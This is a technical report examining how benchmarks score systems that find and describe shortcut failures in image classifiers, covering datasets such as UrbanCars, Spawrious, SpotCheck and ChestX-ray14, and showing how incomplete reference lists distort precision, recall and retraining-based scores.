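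ImageNet-W covers a single known shortcut, a watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed in 2023 that many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar watermark to all the validation images, which made classifiers less accurate and more likely to predict "carton". This is a clean test of reliance on the watermark because the rest of each photograph stays the same. It does not measure reliance on other watermarks or on other shortcuts for cartons.

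A class missing from these lists may have no strong shortcut, or nobody may have examined it. Even for examined classes, the first three lists depend on the features of particular trained networks, and another network may rely on different features.

### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C

Two other variants change the whole image. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic versions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C has photographs with added corruptions such as snow and frost. These are named distribution shifts, but they don't fit this report's definition of a shortcut, because the added snow doesn't go with any particular class.

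Kim and colleagues ran B2T on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They mixed each variant with an equal number of ordinary ImageNet photographs and looked for keywords across all classes at once. These are some of the results, with accuracies in percent:

| Variant | Overall accuracy | Keyword | Score | Accuracy with keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 52.8 | hand drawn illustration | 2.02 | 19.4 |
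| ImageNet-R | 52.8 | tattoo | 1.27 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet-C, snow | 64.6 | snow falling | 3.05 | 27.9 |
| ImageNet-C, snow | 64.6 | rain falling | 2.58 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-C, frost | 67.7 | glass | 0.83 | 47.1 |
| ImageNet-C, frost | 67.7 | window | 0.81 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-C, frost | 67.7 | snow | 0.70 | 70.8 |

"Hand drawn illustration" and "snow falling" are clearly correct. "Window" is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues explain that the frosted images look like scenes behind a window, which makes sense to someone who already knows the images are frosted. Someone who didn't know might collect more photographs of windows, which would probably do little to improve the classifier. "Snow" is closer in meaning to frost, but accuracy on images with that keyword is higher than the overall accuracy.

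The mixture also makes the test easier, as the balanced validation set does in Waterbirds.

### Ants near flowers

Kim and colleagues also looked for shortcuts without starting from a list. They tested CLIP itself as the classifier, which compares each ImageNet photograph with phrases that name the classes. CLIP classified 30.0% of the ant photographs correctly, but only 20.9% of those with "flower" in the caption and 14.7% of those with "flowers". They show one photograph of an ant on a flower, which CLIP misclassified as a bee, and conclude that the classifier associates flowers with bees more than with ants.

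The explanation is plausible, but CLIP may instead be failing because the ants are small or partly hidden in photographs of plants. Accuracy was 19.1% for the keyword "tree", slightly lower than for "flower", although trees have no special connection with bees. Counting how often CLIP answers "bee" for ants on flowers and for ants on trees would help distinguish the two explanations. Moving the same ant from a leaf to a flower, without changing its size, would be a stronger test.

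"Bee" is also a keyword for the misclassified ants, with an accuracy of 12.9%. Some of the photographs might contain bees, or the captioning model may have made the same mistake as the classifier. The captioning model uses CLIP's representation of the image, so the two are not independent.

The finding, if valid, is about CLIP, which did not train on ImageNet's labels and presumably learned to associate bees with flowers from pictures and captions on the web. A classifier trained on ImageNet might have a different problem with ants, or none.

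Three other classes show how much depends on reading beyond the top keyword:

| Class | Overall accuracy | Keywords and accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar | 70.8 | swings 6.3, playground 9.5, person 65.2 |
| Stethoscope | 69.1 | baby 24.4, boy 28.0, student 30.4, doctor 88.4 |
| Monastery | 53.0 | interior 17.6, cathedral 36.7, courtyard 58.5 |

Kim and colleagues report that CLIP confuses horizontal bars in playgrounds with swings. But "swings" has a higher score than "playground", so many of these photographs may show an actual swing. ImageNet allows one label per photograph, so in those photographs "swing" would be a reasonable answer that counts as an error.

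For stethoscopes, they emphasise "baby" because CLIP's wrong answer is "baby pacifier". Accuracy is nearly as low for boys and students as for babies, but very high for doctors. "Stethoscopes on people who aren't doctors" might describe the failure better, but that description would need its own test.

### How BEE reads a shortcut from the weights

If no validation photograph shows firemen without a fire truck, B2T can't detect that firemen alone are enough for the classifier to predict "fire truck". BEE, from Păduraru and colleagues, avoids this problem by examining the classifier's weights.

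The classifier is a single layer on top of CLIP, with one list of weights for each class. Before training, the weights for "fire truck" are CLIP's representation of the words "fire truck". Training on ImageNet moves them towards whatever helps recognise the photographs in that class. If firemen appear in many of those photographs, the weights may move towards CLIP's representation of "firemen". Since the weights and CLIP's representations of words are in the same space, BEE can measure how close a class's weights are to a given word.

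To get candidate words, the system captions the training images and extracts phrases from the captions. It then uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind, to remove phrases related to the classes themselves. On ImageNet, 368,170 candidates remain. The score of candidate $c$ for class $k$ is

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{j} w_j \cdot M(c),$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weights for the class and $M(c)$ is CLIP's representation of the phrase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 with "fire truck" and 0.05 with the class it fits least. Its score for "fire truck" is 0.25. A phrase that fits every class equally well scores zero. BEE sorts the phrases by score and cuts off the list where the curve bends most sharply.

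The formula uses the trained weights without subtracting the initial weights. A phrase can therefore score well because CLIP already placed it near the class name, even if training caused no drift. For example, "reading a newspaper" is a top phrase for the class "crossword", and the two were probably close from the start. Computing the same score with the initial weights would show how much of each result comes from training on ImageNet.

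Păduraru and colleagues offer indirect evidence that ImageNet is responsible, since images based on BEE's phrases also mislead classifiers unconnected to CLIP. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two sources.

### Firemen and a peafowl

To test BEE's findings, they used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make 1,000 images for each of several prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for an animal alone, and the other adds the suspected shortcut for an unrelated class. The table gives the answers of the CLIP-based classifier in percent:

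| Prompt | Correct animal | Class linked to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100.0 | fire truck: 0.0 |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3 | fire truck: 93.4 |
| A Bernese mountain dog | 99.8 | American lobster: 0.0 |
| Shrimp and pasta near a Bernese mountain dog | 10.6 | American lobster: 37.2 |
| A Mexican hairless dog | 47.5 | crossword: 0.0 |
| A man reading a newspaper in a chair, with the dog in his lap | 0.9 | crossword: 36.6 |

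The peafowl result is striking. Adding firemen nearly eliminates the correct answer, and almost every error is the one that BEE's list predicts.

The generator may have caused the errors by drawing the bird badly or leaving it out when the prompt also asked for firemen. The perfect score for the peafowl alone doesn't rule this out, because image generators can fail to combine two subjects that they draw well separately. The concentration of errors on "fire truck" doesn't rule it out either, because a picture of firemen without the bird could easily get that label.

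Păduraru and colleagues checked by hand that the images matched the prompts. Their tests of other classifiers on the same images provide stronger evidence that the bird is there:

| Classifier trained on ImageNet | Peafowl alone | With firemen |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50, original training | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| ResNet-50, later training | 100.0 | 80.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0 | 55.9 |
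| EfficientNetV2-S | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained on other images first | 100.0 | 99.7 |

EfficientNetV2-S classified 983 of the 1,000 images with firemen as "peafowl", and ViT-H/14 classified 997 that way. With 1,000 possible classes, either model was unlikely to output "peafowl" unless the image showed a recognisable one. The generator can therefore have left out or ruined the bird in only a handful of images, far too few to explain the 94.7-point drop. These results can't rule out a fire truck behind the firemen, so ruling that out still depends on the check by hand.

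The same table shows how much the failure depends on the classifier. Firemen are a serious problem for the CLIP-based classifier but hardly a problem for EfficientNetV2-S. Even the two versions of ResNet-50, which share an architecture but use different training recipes, differ by 50 points.

For these other classifiers, Păduraru and colleagues report only how often the answer was correct. Some of the errors could come from crowded pictures and have nothing to do with fire trucks. Images of police officers with a peafowl would help show whether firemen in particular cause the errors.

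They also used a second generator, ChatGPT-4o, to make 20 images of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter. The CLIP-based classifier got every image right without the firefighter and half of them right with the firefighter, and all its errors were "fire truck". This supports the existence of the shortcut but not its size. With 20 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, well above the 5.3% from FLUX. They say that real photographs they found on Google News gave the same result, but they don't state how many they found.

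The two dog tests are weaker. The classifier labelled 52.2% of the images with shrimp as neither the dog nor the lobster. The prompt also asked for pasta, and ImageNet has a carbonara class, so some of those labels may correctly name another object in the picture. Similarly, a crossword label may be correct for an image with a newspaper. The Mexican hairless dog was also hard to recognise on its own, and without results from other classifiers, it is unclear whether the generator or the CLIP-based classifier was at fault.

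## Planted failures: several shortcuts, or a complete list

ImageNet has too many possible shortcuts for anyone to list, so some researchers build images or classifiers with failures they chose in advance. The answer key can then list more than one shortcut, unlike the key for Waterbirds. In one case, the researchers can argue that their key is complete.

### UrbanCars: two shortcuts in every picture

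*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background scene. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, beside objects like fire hydrants, and country cars on forest or field roads, beside animals like cows.

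In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. The table shows the resulting image counts for each class and the accuracy of an ERM classifier. The image counts are based on the assumption that the 4,000 images per class reported in *ExMap* (2024) are all training images. The accuracies are calculated from the average accuracy and the drops that Li and colleagues report.

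| Background | Object | Share of class | Training images per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 3,610 | about 99% |
| doesn't match | matches | 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
| matches | doesn't match | 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
| doesn't match | doesn't match | 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

Either cue, the background or the nearby object, is usually enough for a correct answer. Losing one lowers accuracy by 11 to 15 points, but losing both lowers it by 69, far more than the sum of the separate drops. The description "urban cars on country roads" omits that the classifier usually gets such a car right when it is beside a stop sign and wrong when it is beside a cow.

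A system that reports only the background gets a listed recall of 100% on Waterbirds but 50% here. It has a fair chance of finding both shortcuts because the validation and test sets are balanced, as in Waterbirds, and have 1,000 images each, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). At the accuracies above, a balanced set of that size would produce about 259 errors. Over 80% of them would have a mismatched background, and over 80% would have a mismatched object.

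Stopping at the first shortcut can do real harm. Li and colleagues trained classifiers with group DRO, using labels for one shortcut or both, and measured how many points of accuracy each lost when a cue didn't match:

| Labels used in training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
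| both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. A developer who trusted a description that named only the background, and corrected for that, would get a classifier that relies much more on fire hydrants and cows.

The shortcut a system finds first may depend on when during training it examines the classifier. After one pass through the training data, the ERM classifier's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. This could matter for the system in *Say My Name*, which examines the classifier at only one point in training. Kappiyath and colleagues observe that simple ways of identifying shortcuts work well when there is only one but have difficulty when there are several. Their method, Sebra, is meant to handle several, but a rerun in *Peel, Don't Whack*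 (2026) had mixed results. The loss was 3.8 points for the background and 14.8 for the object, and the object figure varied a lot across three training runs.

The same paper's measurements of ERM suggest that evaluators shouldn't treat either shortcut as the main one. A mismatched object lowered accuracy slightly more than a mismatched background did (10.1 points against 8.3), the reverse of the earlier result. But swapping only the background changed more of the classifier's answers than swapping only the object (22.9% against 18.0%).

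Each UrbanCars image consists of layers that can be changed separately. *Inference Dynamics* describes replacing the background while keeping the car and the object in place, or removing the object to reveal the scene beneath it. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a classifier relies on each listed shortcut, which CelebA's photographs don't allow.

*ExMap* has versions of UrbanCars that list only one of its two shortcuts, made by merging the groups that differ only in the other. The merging seems to change only the labels and leave the fire hydrants in the pictures. A system that named the hydrants on the version that lists only the background would be right but get no credit. The full list may also have gaps, such as the link between car colour and class that Kappiyath and colleagues reported.

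### Spawrious: backgrounds shared between classes

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, all generated from text prompts. The prompts also vary fur colour, pose and time of day, so these are less likely to correlate with the label by accident than bird colour is in Waterbirds.

Spawrious has two kinds of correlation, each at three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own usual background. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds. These are the hard versions:

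| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle, a few on beaches | mountain | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain, a few on beaches | snow | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow, a few on beaches | desert | mountain, desert | beach, snow |
| Corgi | desert, a few on beaches | jungle | mountain, desert | beach, snow |

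A small ImageNet-pretrained network trained with ERM got 65.7% right on the one-to-one test and 47.0% on the many-to-many test.

The many-to-many version raises a scoring question that UrbanCars doesn't. A beach background lets the classifier narrow the dog to a bulldog or a dachshund, but not distinguish between the two. A full description of the failure would be something like "bulldogs and dachshunds in deserts or on mountains, mistaken for labradors or corgis". "Bulldogs in the desert" is true but covers only one of the eight combinations in the test set. An evaluator has to decide whether to score it as a hit, as an eighth of a hit or as too narrow.

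The test sets also don't suit every description system. In the hard one-to-one version, every test bulldog is on a mountain, so B2T would give "mountain" a score near zero, as with the shelves in MetaShift. Evaluators could avoid this by adding unused images of bulldogs in the jungle.

The way Lynch and colleagues filtered their images gives caption-based systems an advantage. The image generator sometimes left out the dog, so they captioned every picture and kept only those whose captions contained important words such as "dog". A captioning model can therefore describe the remaining pictures, which isn't true of photographs in general.

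### SpotCheck: a list with nothing missing

Two planted shortcuts are more informative than one, but a description that matches neither could still be true. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this doubt. Its pictures show squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or speckled background, and the classifier has to detect whether a square is present. Six to eight features vary in each dataset, such as whether a circle is present or whether the square has stripes.

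They then plant one to three slices, each defined by five to seven features. In a simpler example from the paper, the slice is every picture with both a square and a circle. They mislabel all the training pictures in the slice, so the classifier learns to predict "no square" when a picture contains both shapes. The test pictures are labeled correctly, so these predictions count as errors.

The next step is to check that the classifiers have no failures besides the planted ones. They got about 99% of validation pictures right outside the planted slices and almost none right inside them. The 99% average could hide only a small additional failure, such as one in a slice defined by seven yes-or-no features, which contains about one picture in 128. The features of every picture are known, so anyone can check each combination for such a failure.

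The methods under test return sets of images. Write $S_1, \dots, S_M$ for the planted slices and $R_1, \dots, R_K$ for the returned sets. The precision of a returned set for a slice is

$$P(R_k, S_m) = \frac{|R_k \cap S_m|}{|R_k|},$$

and the set belongs to the slice if this is at least 0.8. The coverage $C_m$ is the share of slice $S_m$ that appears in the returned sets belonging to it, taken together. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices with a coverage of at least 0.8, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned sets that belong to no slice:

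$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(C_m \ge 0.8), \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\Big(\max_m P(R_k, S_m) < 0.8\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two planted slices of 100 pictures each, and a method returns three sets. The first two sets contain 50 pictures each, of which 45 and 42 come from the first slice, with no overlap. Both sets belong to that slice, and together they cover 87% of it. The third set has 40 pictures, half of them from the second slice, so it belongs to neither slice. The discovery rate is one half and the false discovery rate is one third.

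Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the true slices. Otherwise, a returned set that matches no entry can't be counted as false. In a dataset of photographs, such a set might be a real failure that nobody has listed, and Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody could check every meaningful subset of a real dataset.

### Shapes and photographs give different rankings

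They ran four methods on 100 combinations of a dataset, planted slices and a trained classifier. One method, PlaneSpot, is their own. It reduces the classifier's internal representation of the images to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence, and groups nearby images.

They then repeated the experiment on photographs from COCO. For example, a classifier might be trained to detect animals, with wrong labels for every zebra and for every elephant shown with a person.

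| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The low false discovery rates cover less than the formula suggests. Plumb and colleagues calculate them only over the top-ranked sets that a method needs to reach its discovery rate, so a method that returns two good sets followed by eight useless ones can have a false discovery rate of zero. A user who reads all ten sets could see a much higher share of false ones. The rates also leave out every case where a method found nothing, which probably favors Barlow most.

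They tuned each method on 20 further cases with known planted slices. Tuning matters a lot for Spotlight, whose discovery rate in those cases ranged from 0.48 to 0.88 depending on one setting. Someone with an ordinary classifier has no planted slices to tune on.

All four methods did worse as the number of planted slices grew, often because they merged several slices into one set. For the slices that PlaneSpot missed, 57% of the images were in merged sets. The researchers inspected ten such cases, and in eight the slices were clearly separate on the map, so the error came from the clustering. Describing a merged set in words would probably make things worse, because a caption summary would be based on what the images share, and two unrelated failures may share nothing useful.

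On COCO, every method's discovery rate fell, even though the thresholds for precision and coverage were lowered to 0.5. PlaneSpot still came first and Barlow last, but Domino and Spotlight swapped places, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on images much more like COCO's photographs than like coloured squares. Anyone choosing between Domino and Spotlight from the shape results alone would probably choose the wrong one for photographs.

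Only 65 of the 90 COCO classifiers learned every failure planted in them. A failure counted as learned if the share of target objects detected was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside. The success rate was 26 out of 30 with one planted slice and 19 out of 30 with three. Classifiers were less likely to learn failures on narrow slices, such as "elephants with people", than on broad ones, such as "zebras", so dropping the 25 failed cases favours methods that are good at broad slices. The classifiers may also have failures that nobody planted, so there is no false discovery rate for COCO.

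### Applying the metrics to descriptions

These methods' scores don't depend on words. The planting procedure and the completeness check would work just as well for a system that writes text, but scoring would require a way to turn each description into a set of images. This is easy with SpotCheck's shapes if the description uses the known features, because an evaluator can draw a thousand new pictures of "striped squares with text" and calculate what share falls in a planted slice.

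Checking coverage as well as precision would be especially useful for text descriptions. "Zebras with people" is perfectly precise if the classifier fails on all zebras, but a developer who read it would look for a problem with people. Plumb and colleagues found a similar risk in examples from the paper on Domino, where the planted slice was people wearing glasses and the returned images showed men wearing glasses. A reader could easily conclude from those images that the classifier has a gender bias.

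A correct answer can fail to match even a complete list, because the same failures can have two equally good descriptions. Suppose a classifier fails on every picture that contains a circle or text, and each appears in half the pictures independently. The list might contain "pictures with a circle" and "pictures with text but no circle". A system might return "pictures with text" and "pictures with a circle but no text", which together cover exactly the same images. Its discovery rate would still be zero, because the pictures with text are split evenly between the two listed slices, and the pictures with a circle but no text make up only half of the circle slice. Plumb and colleagues prevent this by requiring any two planted slices to have different values for at least two of the same features. Real failures needn't be so well separated, and a human or a language model comparing the two pairs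 of descriptions might also miss that they are equivalent.

They also propose a test that needs no list. People would look at the returned images and describe where they think the classifier fails. The researchers would then measure the classifier's accuracy on new images that fit those descriptions. This would score the descriptions directly, but it couldn't reveal failures that everyone had missed.

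### 130 models with a built-in preference

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* contains the best-developed successor for systems that write text. Its benchmark has 130 models, which are assembled, not trained, to rely on a chosen attribute. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, a bird model built to rely on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird anywhere else, and the researchers can set how much lower. The 18 kinds of attribute include colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

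The paper's own system, SAIA, is a language model that can generate and edit images, test them on the model being studied and write a conclusion. To score how predictive a conclusion is, the researchers generate ten images that should get a high score from that model if the conclusion is right and ten that should get a low one, then count how often the model's scores match. They also ask GPT-4 which of two conclusions is closer to the true description.

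SAIA beats the other systems on both measures, but the predictiveness score closely resembles the test SAIA uses to revise its own conclusions, which gives it an advantage. GPT-4's choices are a more independent measure, and they show a modest lead for SAIA. When the built-in preferences were strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Ten extra models have two planted attributes each. Five need both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five accept either one. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that need both, but in only one of the five that accept either. A version without self-reflection never found both. According to the paper, SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute that works.

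Five models are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits UrbanCars, where either cue is also usually enough. A system that changes the background and leaves the fire hydrant in place would measure only a modest drop, and once it had confirmed the background, little would prompt it to look for other cues. Benchmarks with one planted attribute per model can't detect this weakness.

The assembled models also have an advantage over mislabelled training data, because the planted preference is built in and doesn't depend on what a network learns. But the list of failures is complete only for the rule that the researchers added, since the object detector and the attribute checker are ordinary trained models with biases of their own. SAIA reports that another detector, YOLOv8, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. If the detector inside a benchmark model has a similar bias, GPT-4 would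 give no credit to a system that described it correctly.

### Completeness against realism

SpotCheck comes closest to a complete list, but its images show flat shapes and its failures are unnatural. Plumb and colleagues also tried weaker ways to plant failures, which worked less well. When they gave each training image in a slice a 50% chance of getting the wrong label, 36 of 50 classifiers learned every planted failure. With a 30% chance, five did. Leaving the slice out of training altogether, which is closer to how rare cases go wrong in practice, never worked. The classifiers in the main experiment therefore fail because they were trained on wrong labels, and they fail almost every time. This makes their problem much more obvious than that of a classifier that gets 60% of waterbirds on land right.

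*GH-ESD* (2025) instead introduces a benchmark of slices that experts defined from naturally occurring failures of models that detect or outline objects. The experts' list can omit true failures, so a description that matches no entry is again hard to judge.

For now, it makes sense to use both kinds of test for different questions. Planted shapes can show whether a system invents failures, merges them or stops after one, and a system that does badly on them needs fixing before anyone trusts it on photographs. But the COCO results are a good reason not to use a system's discovery rate on planted shapes, or its rank among competitors, to predict how it will do on photographs.

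Benchmark makers could also measure how far their lists of planted failures fall short, instead of assuming, as they usually do, that the lists are complete. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judging AI answers to visually impaired people, uses a language model to plant one or two failures in each good answer. Two people checked 200 of the results and found the planted failure in 94.8% of them and an unintended failure in 6.8%. Benchmark makers could run a similar check on a sample of Spawrious images or assembled models.

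## What missing entries do to the score

Suppose a system returns $K$ descriptions. $H$ of them are hits, $V$ are valid but unlisted, and $F$ are false, so $K = H + V + F$. An evaluator who has only the reference list can't tell the last two kinds apart and usually counts both as errors. The precision that this evaluator measures is therefore lower than the true precision whenever $V$ is above zero:

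$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{H}{K}, \qquad \text{true precision} = \frac{H+V}{K}.$$

Subtracting the measured precision from one gives $(V+F)/K$. That is only an upper bound on the share of false descriptions, which is $F/K$.

If this lowered every system's score by the same proportion, it wouldn't affect comparisons. But the two precisions are related by

$$\frac{H}{K} = \frac{H+V}{K} \times \frac{H}{H+V},$$

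where the last fraction is the share of a system's correct findings that happen to be on the list. This share can differ a lot between systems, and then the ranking can reverse:

| | Hits | Valid but unlisted | False | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| System B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

If B reported a fourth valid finding that was missing from the list, its true precision would rise to 83% but its measured precision would fall to 17%. A developer who tuned B on the measured score would therefore make it stop after the first hit.

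The B2T keywords from the earlier sections show how wide the uncertainty can be. On Waterbirds, 18 keywords have a positive score, 11 of them are hits on a generous reading, and nobody has tested the other seven. Measured precision is therefore 61%, but true precision could be from 61% to 100%. For blond people in CelebA, 12 keywords have a positive score and only "man" is a hit, so measured precision is 8%. If "player" and "artist" turned out to be valid, true precision would be at least 25%. Kim and colleagues use a cut-off of 1.0 when they compare classifiers. Keeping only keywords that score above it leaves just "man", which raises measured precision from 8% to 100% without anyone checking more keywords.

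### Recall on a list with one entry

When the reference list has one entry, listed recall can only be 0% or 100%. In Waterbirds, "forest" and "woods" both match the background entry, so the second match doesn't raise recall, and neither does anything else the system returns.

Missing entries can raise or lower recall, but they can only lower precision. Suppose a classifier relies on five shortcuts and the list contains one. A system that names only the listed shortcut gets a listed recall of 100%, although it has found just one of the five, while a system that names the other four gets 0%. Correcting these figures requires knowing that there are five shortcuts in total, which is why Plumb and colleagues built datasets with planted failures to measure recall and false discoveries.

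A pass-or-fail score is also unstable for systems whose output varies between runs. If a system names the listed shortcut in 70% of runs, its recall in a single run is still either 0% or 100%. Averaging over several datasets helps, but with two datasets the average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Chest drains that were missing from the labels

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, has labels for 14 findings, including pneumothorax, but no label for chest drains.

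The link between chest tubes and the pneumothorax label became known only after the dataset's release. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* cites the concern that images with chest tubes often carried the label. A classifier trained on such images can learn to recognise the tube, and may then miss a pneumothorax in patients who don't have a tube yet. Most of these patients are untreated, so they have the most to gain from a correct answer.

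A good overall score can hide poor performance on some images. Medical classifiers are often scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If each kind of positive is compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC is the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain and the classifier has an AUC of 0.95 on those and 0.70 on the rest. The overall AUC is 0.90, which looks fine.

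*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) names the general problem. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect how well a model works. The paper attributes much of the problem to incomplete label schemas and finds performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

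If a description system had examined a ChestX-ray14 classifier in 2017 and returned "pneumothorax without a chest drain", an evaluator with only the 14 released labels as the answer key would have marked it wrong. A few years later, the same description of the same classifier would have been marked correct, and was perhaps the most useful one in the output.

Adding more metadata to the answer key would help only if it included the right attribute. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata most readily available to developers. A hospital may record a patient's age and sex with every image but have no field for drains. The 2019 paper measures hidden subsets in three ways, by completing the label schema, auditing the model's errors, and searching for subsets with an algorithm. Only the first directly adds entries to the answer key, and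 it depends on somebody thinking of the missing label.

The pneumothorax search paper combines ChestX-ray14 with two other collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to reduce the problem. This may dilute a quirk of one dataset. But doctors everywhere insert drains after they diagnose a pneumothorax, so the other collections probably contain the same link between drains and the diagnosis. Checking this would again require labels for drains.

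### Accuracy after retraining uses the same list

Some evaluations avoid matching words. They use the descriptions to train a new classifier and measure whether its worst-group accuracy improves. No one has to decide whether "bamboo" counts as "land", but the score still depends on the list because worst-group accuracy covers only the listed groups.

Kim and colleagues evaluate B2T this way. They run group DRO on the groups that CLIP assigned from the keywords, then measure accuracy on the worst of the four documented groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is 90.7%, compared with 62.6% for ERM and 89.9% for group DRO with the dataset's own background labels. On CelebA, it is 90.4% with the keyword and 90.0% with the dataset's labels.

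These results are good evidence that "forest", "ocean" and "man" are accurate enough to replace hand-made labels for the listed shortcuts, but they provide almost no information about the other keywords. The CelebA groups come from comparing "man" and "male" with prompts that name no group, so "player" and "artist" are not used. The list may also influence training, because the researchers choose both the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, presumably using the documented groups there too.

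Suppose one system also found that a Waterbirds classifier does badly on birds in flight, and retraining fixed this. As an invented example, say flying birds make up 5% of every group and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 88%. Each group's accuracy would go up by 1.4 points. Kim and colleagues report variation of ±1.3 points for group DRO with the dataset's own labels, so a large improvement for flying birds would be hard to distinguish from noise.

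The score can also leave out harm involving shortcuts that aren't on the list. On UrbanCars, as the previous section described, training with background labels more than doubled the accuracy lost when the nearby object didn't match. Suppose the list had contained only the background. On a balanced test set, half the cars with a mismatched background also have a mismatched object. Averaged over both halves, these cars would lose about 30 points after training with background labels, compared with about 42 for ERM, so the score would show only an improvement.

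### A nonsense keyword

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of including a useless keyword by defining the CelebA groups with "man" and "face" instead of "man" alone. Every photograph shows a face, so "face" should split the images more or less at random. Worst-group accuracy was 90.00% with "face" and 90.37% without it. If blond men are the worst group, this difference is again less than one photograph.

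A few bad keywords apparently do little damage when retraining a classifier, which is reassuring for retraining but a problem for scoring descriptions. A system that returns "man" and a false finding gets the same retraining score as one that returns "man" alone. Unlike measured precision, the retraining score doesn't penalise valid unlisted findings, but it achieves this by barely penalising false ones. The test covers only one nonsense keyword, alongside one very good one. A long list of bad keywords could split the data into many tiny groups, and group DRO might then work less well.

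### UNBOX, which sees only probabilities

In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) apply the same retraining test to a system that has much less information than B2T. The system has no access to the classifier's weights or to any photographs. It can only submit an image and read the probability of each class.

The system searches for a text prompt whose picture the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. For Waterbirds, the search starts from "a picture of a bird". An image generator draws the prompt, and the classifier returns a probability $s_t$ for, say, "waterbird". UNBOX then computes

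$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\ \tau - s_t),$$

where $\bar{s}_{t-1}$ is a running average of earlier probabilities and $\tau$ is a target, which is 0.9 in the search for shortcuts. Suppose the running average is 0.20 and the new picture scores 0.35. Then $T_t$ is 0.15, so the prompt is improving, and $I_t$ is 0.55, so it still has a long way to go.

A lookup table turns these two numbers into stock sentences, for example that the prompt is on the right track but needs larger changes. One language model uses these sentences to suggest an edit, and another rewrites the prompt. Both can use a memory of the best prompts so far, the individual words that scored well when drawn alone, and the last ten suggestions. Carnemolla and colleagues found that without this memory, the search tended to drop promising ideas and repeat itself.

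UNBOX uses a vision-language model to list five details in each picture that scores high enough, then ranks the details by how often they come up during the whole search. On Waterbirds, this gives "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The search can take up to 1,000 steps per class, or just over four hours at about 15 seconds per step on two high-end graphics cards.

Strictly speaking, the output says what makes the classifier answer "waterbird", and the failure has to be inferred from it: if water pushes the answer towards "waterbird", landbirds on water are at risk. To score the words, Carnemolla and colleagues follow B2T. CLIP marks the training images that fit the opposite class's words better than their own, and group DRO retrains a classifier on the resulting groups. Their comparison also includes LADDER and DEXTER, two other systems that describe shortcuts in words. These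 are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Group DRO with the dataset's labels | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| UNBOX | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| B2T | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| DEXTER | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| LADDER | 92.4 | 89.2 |

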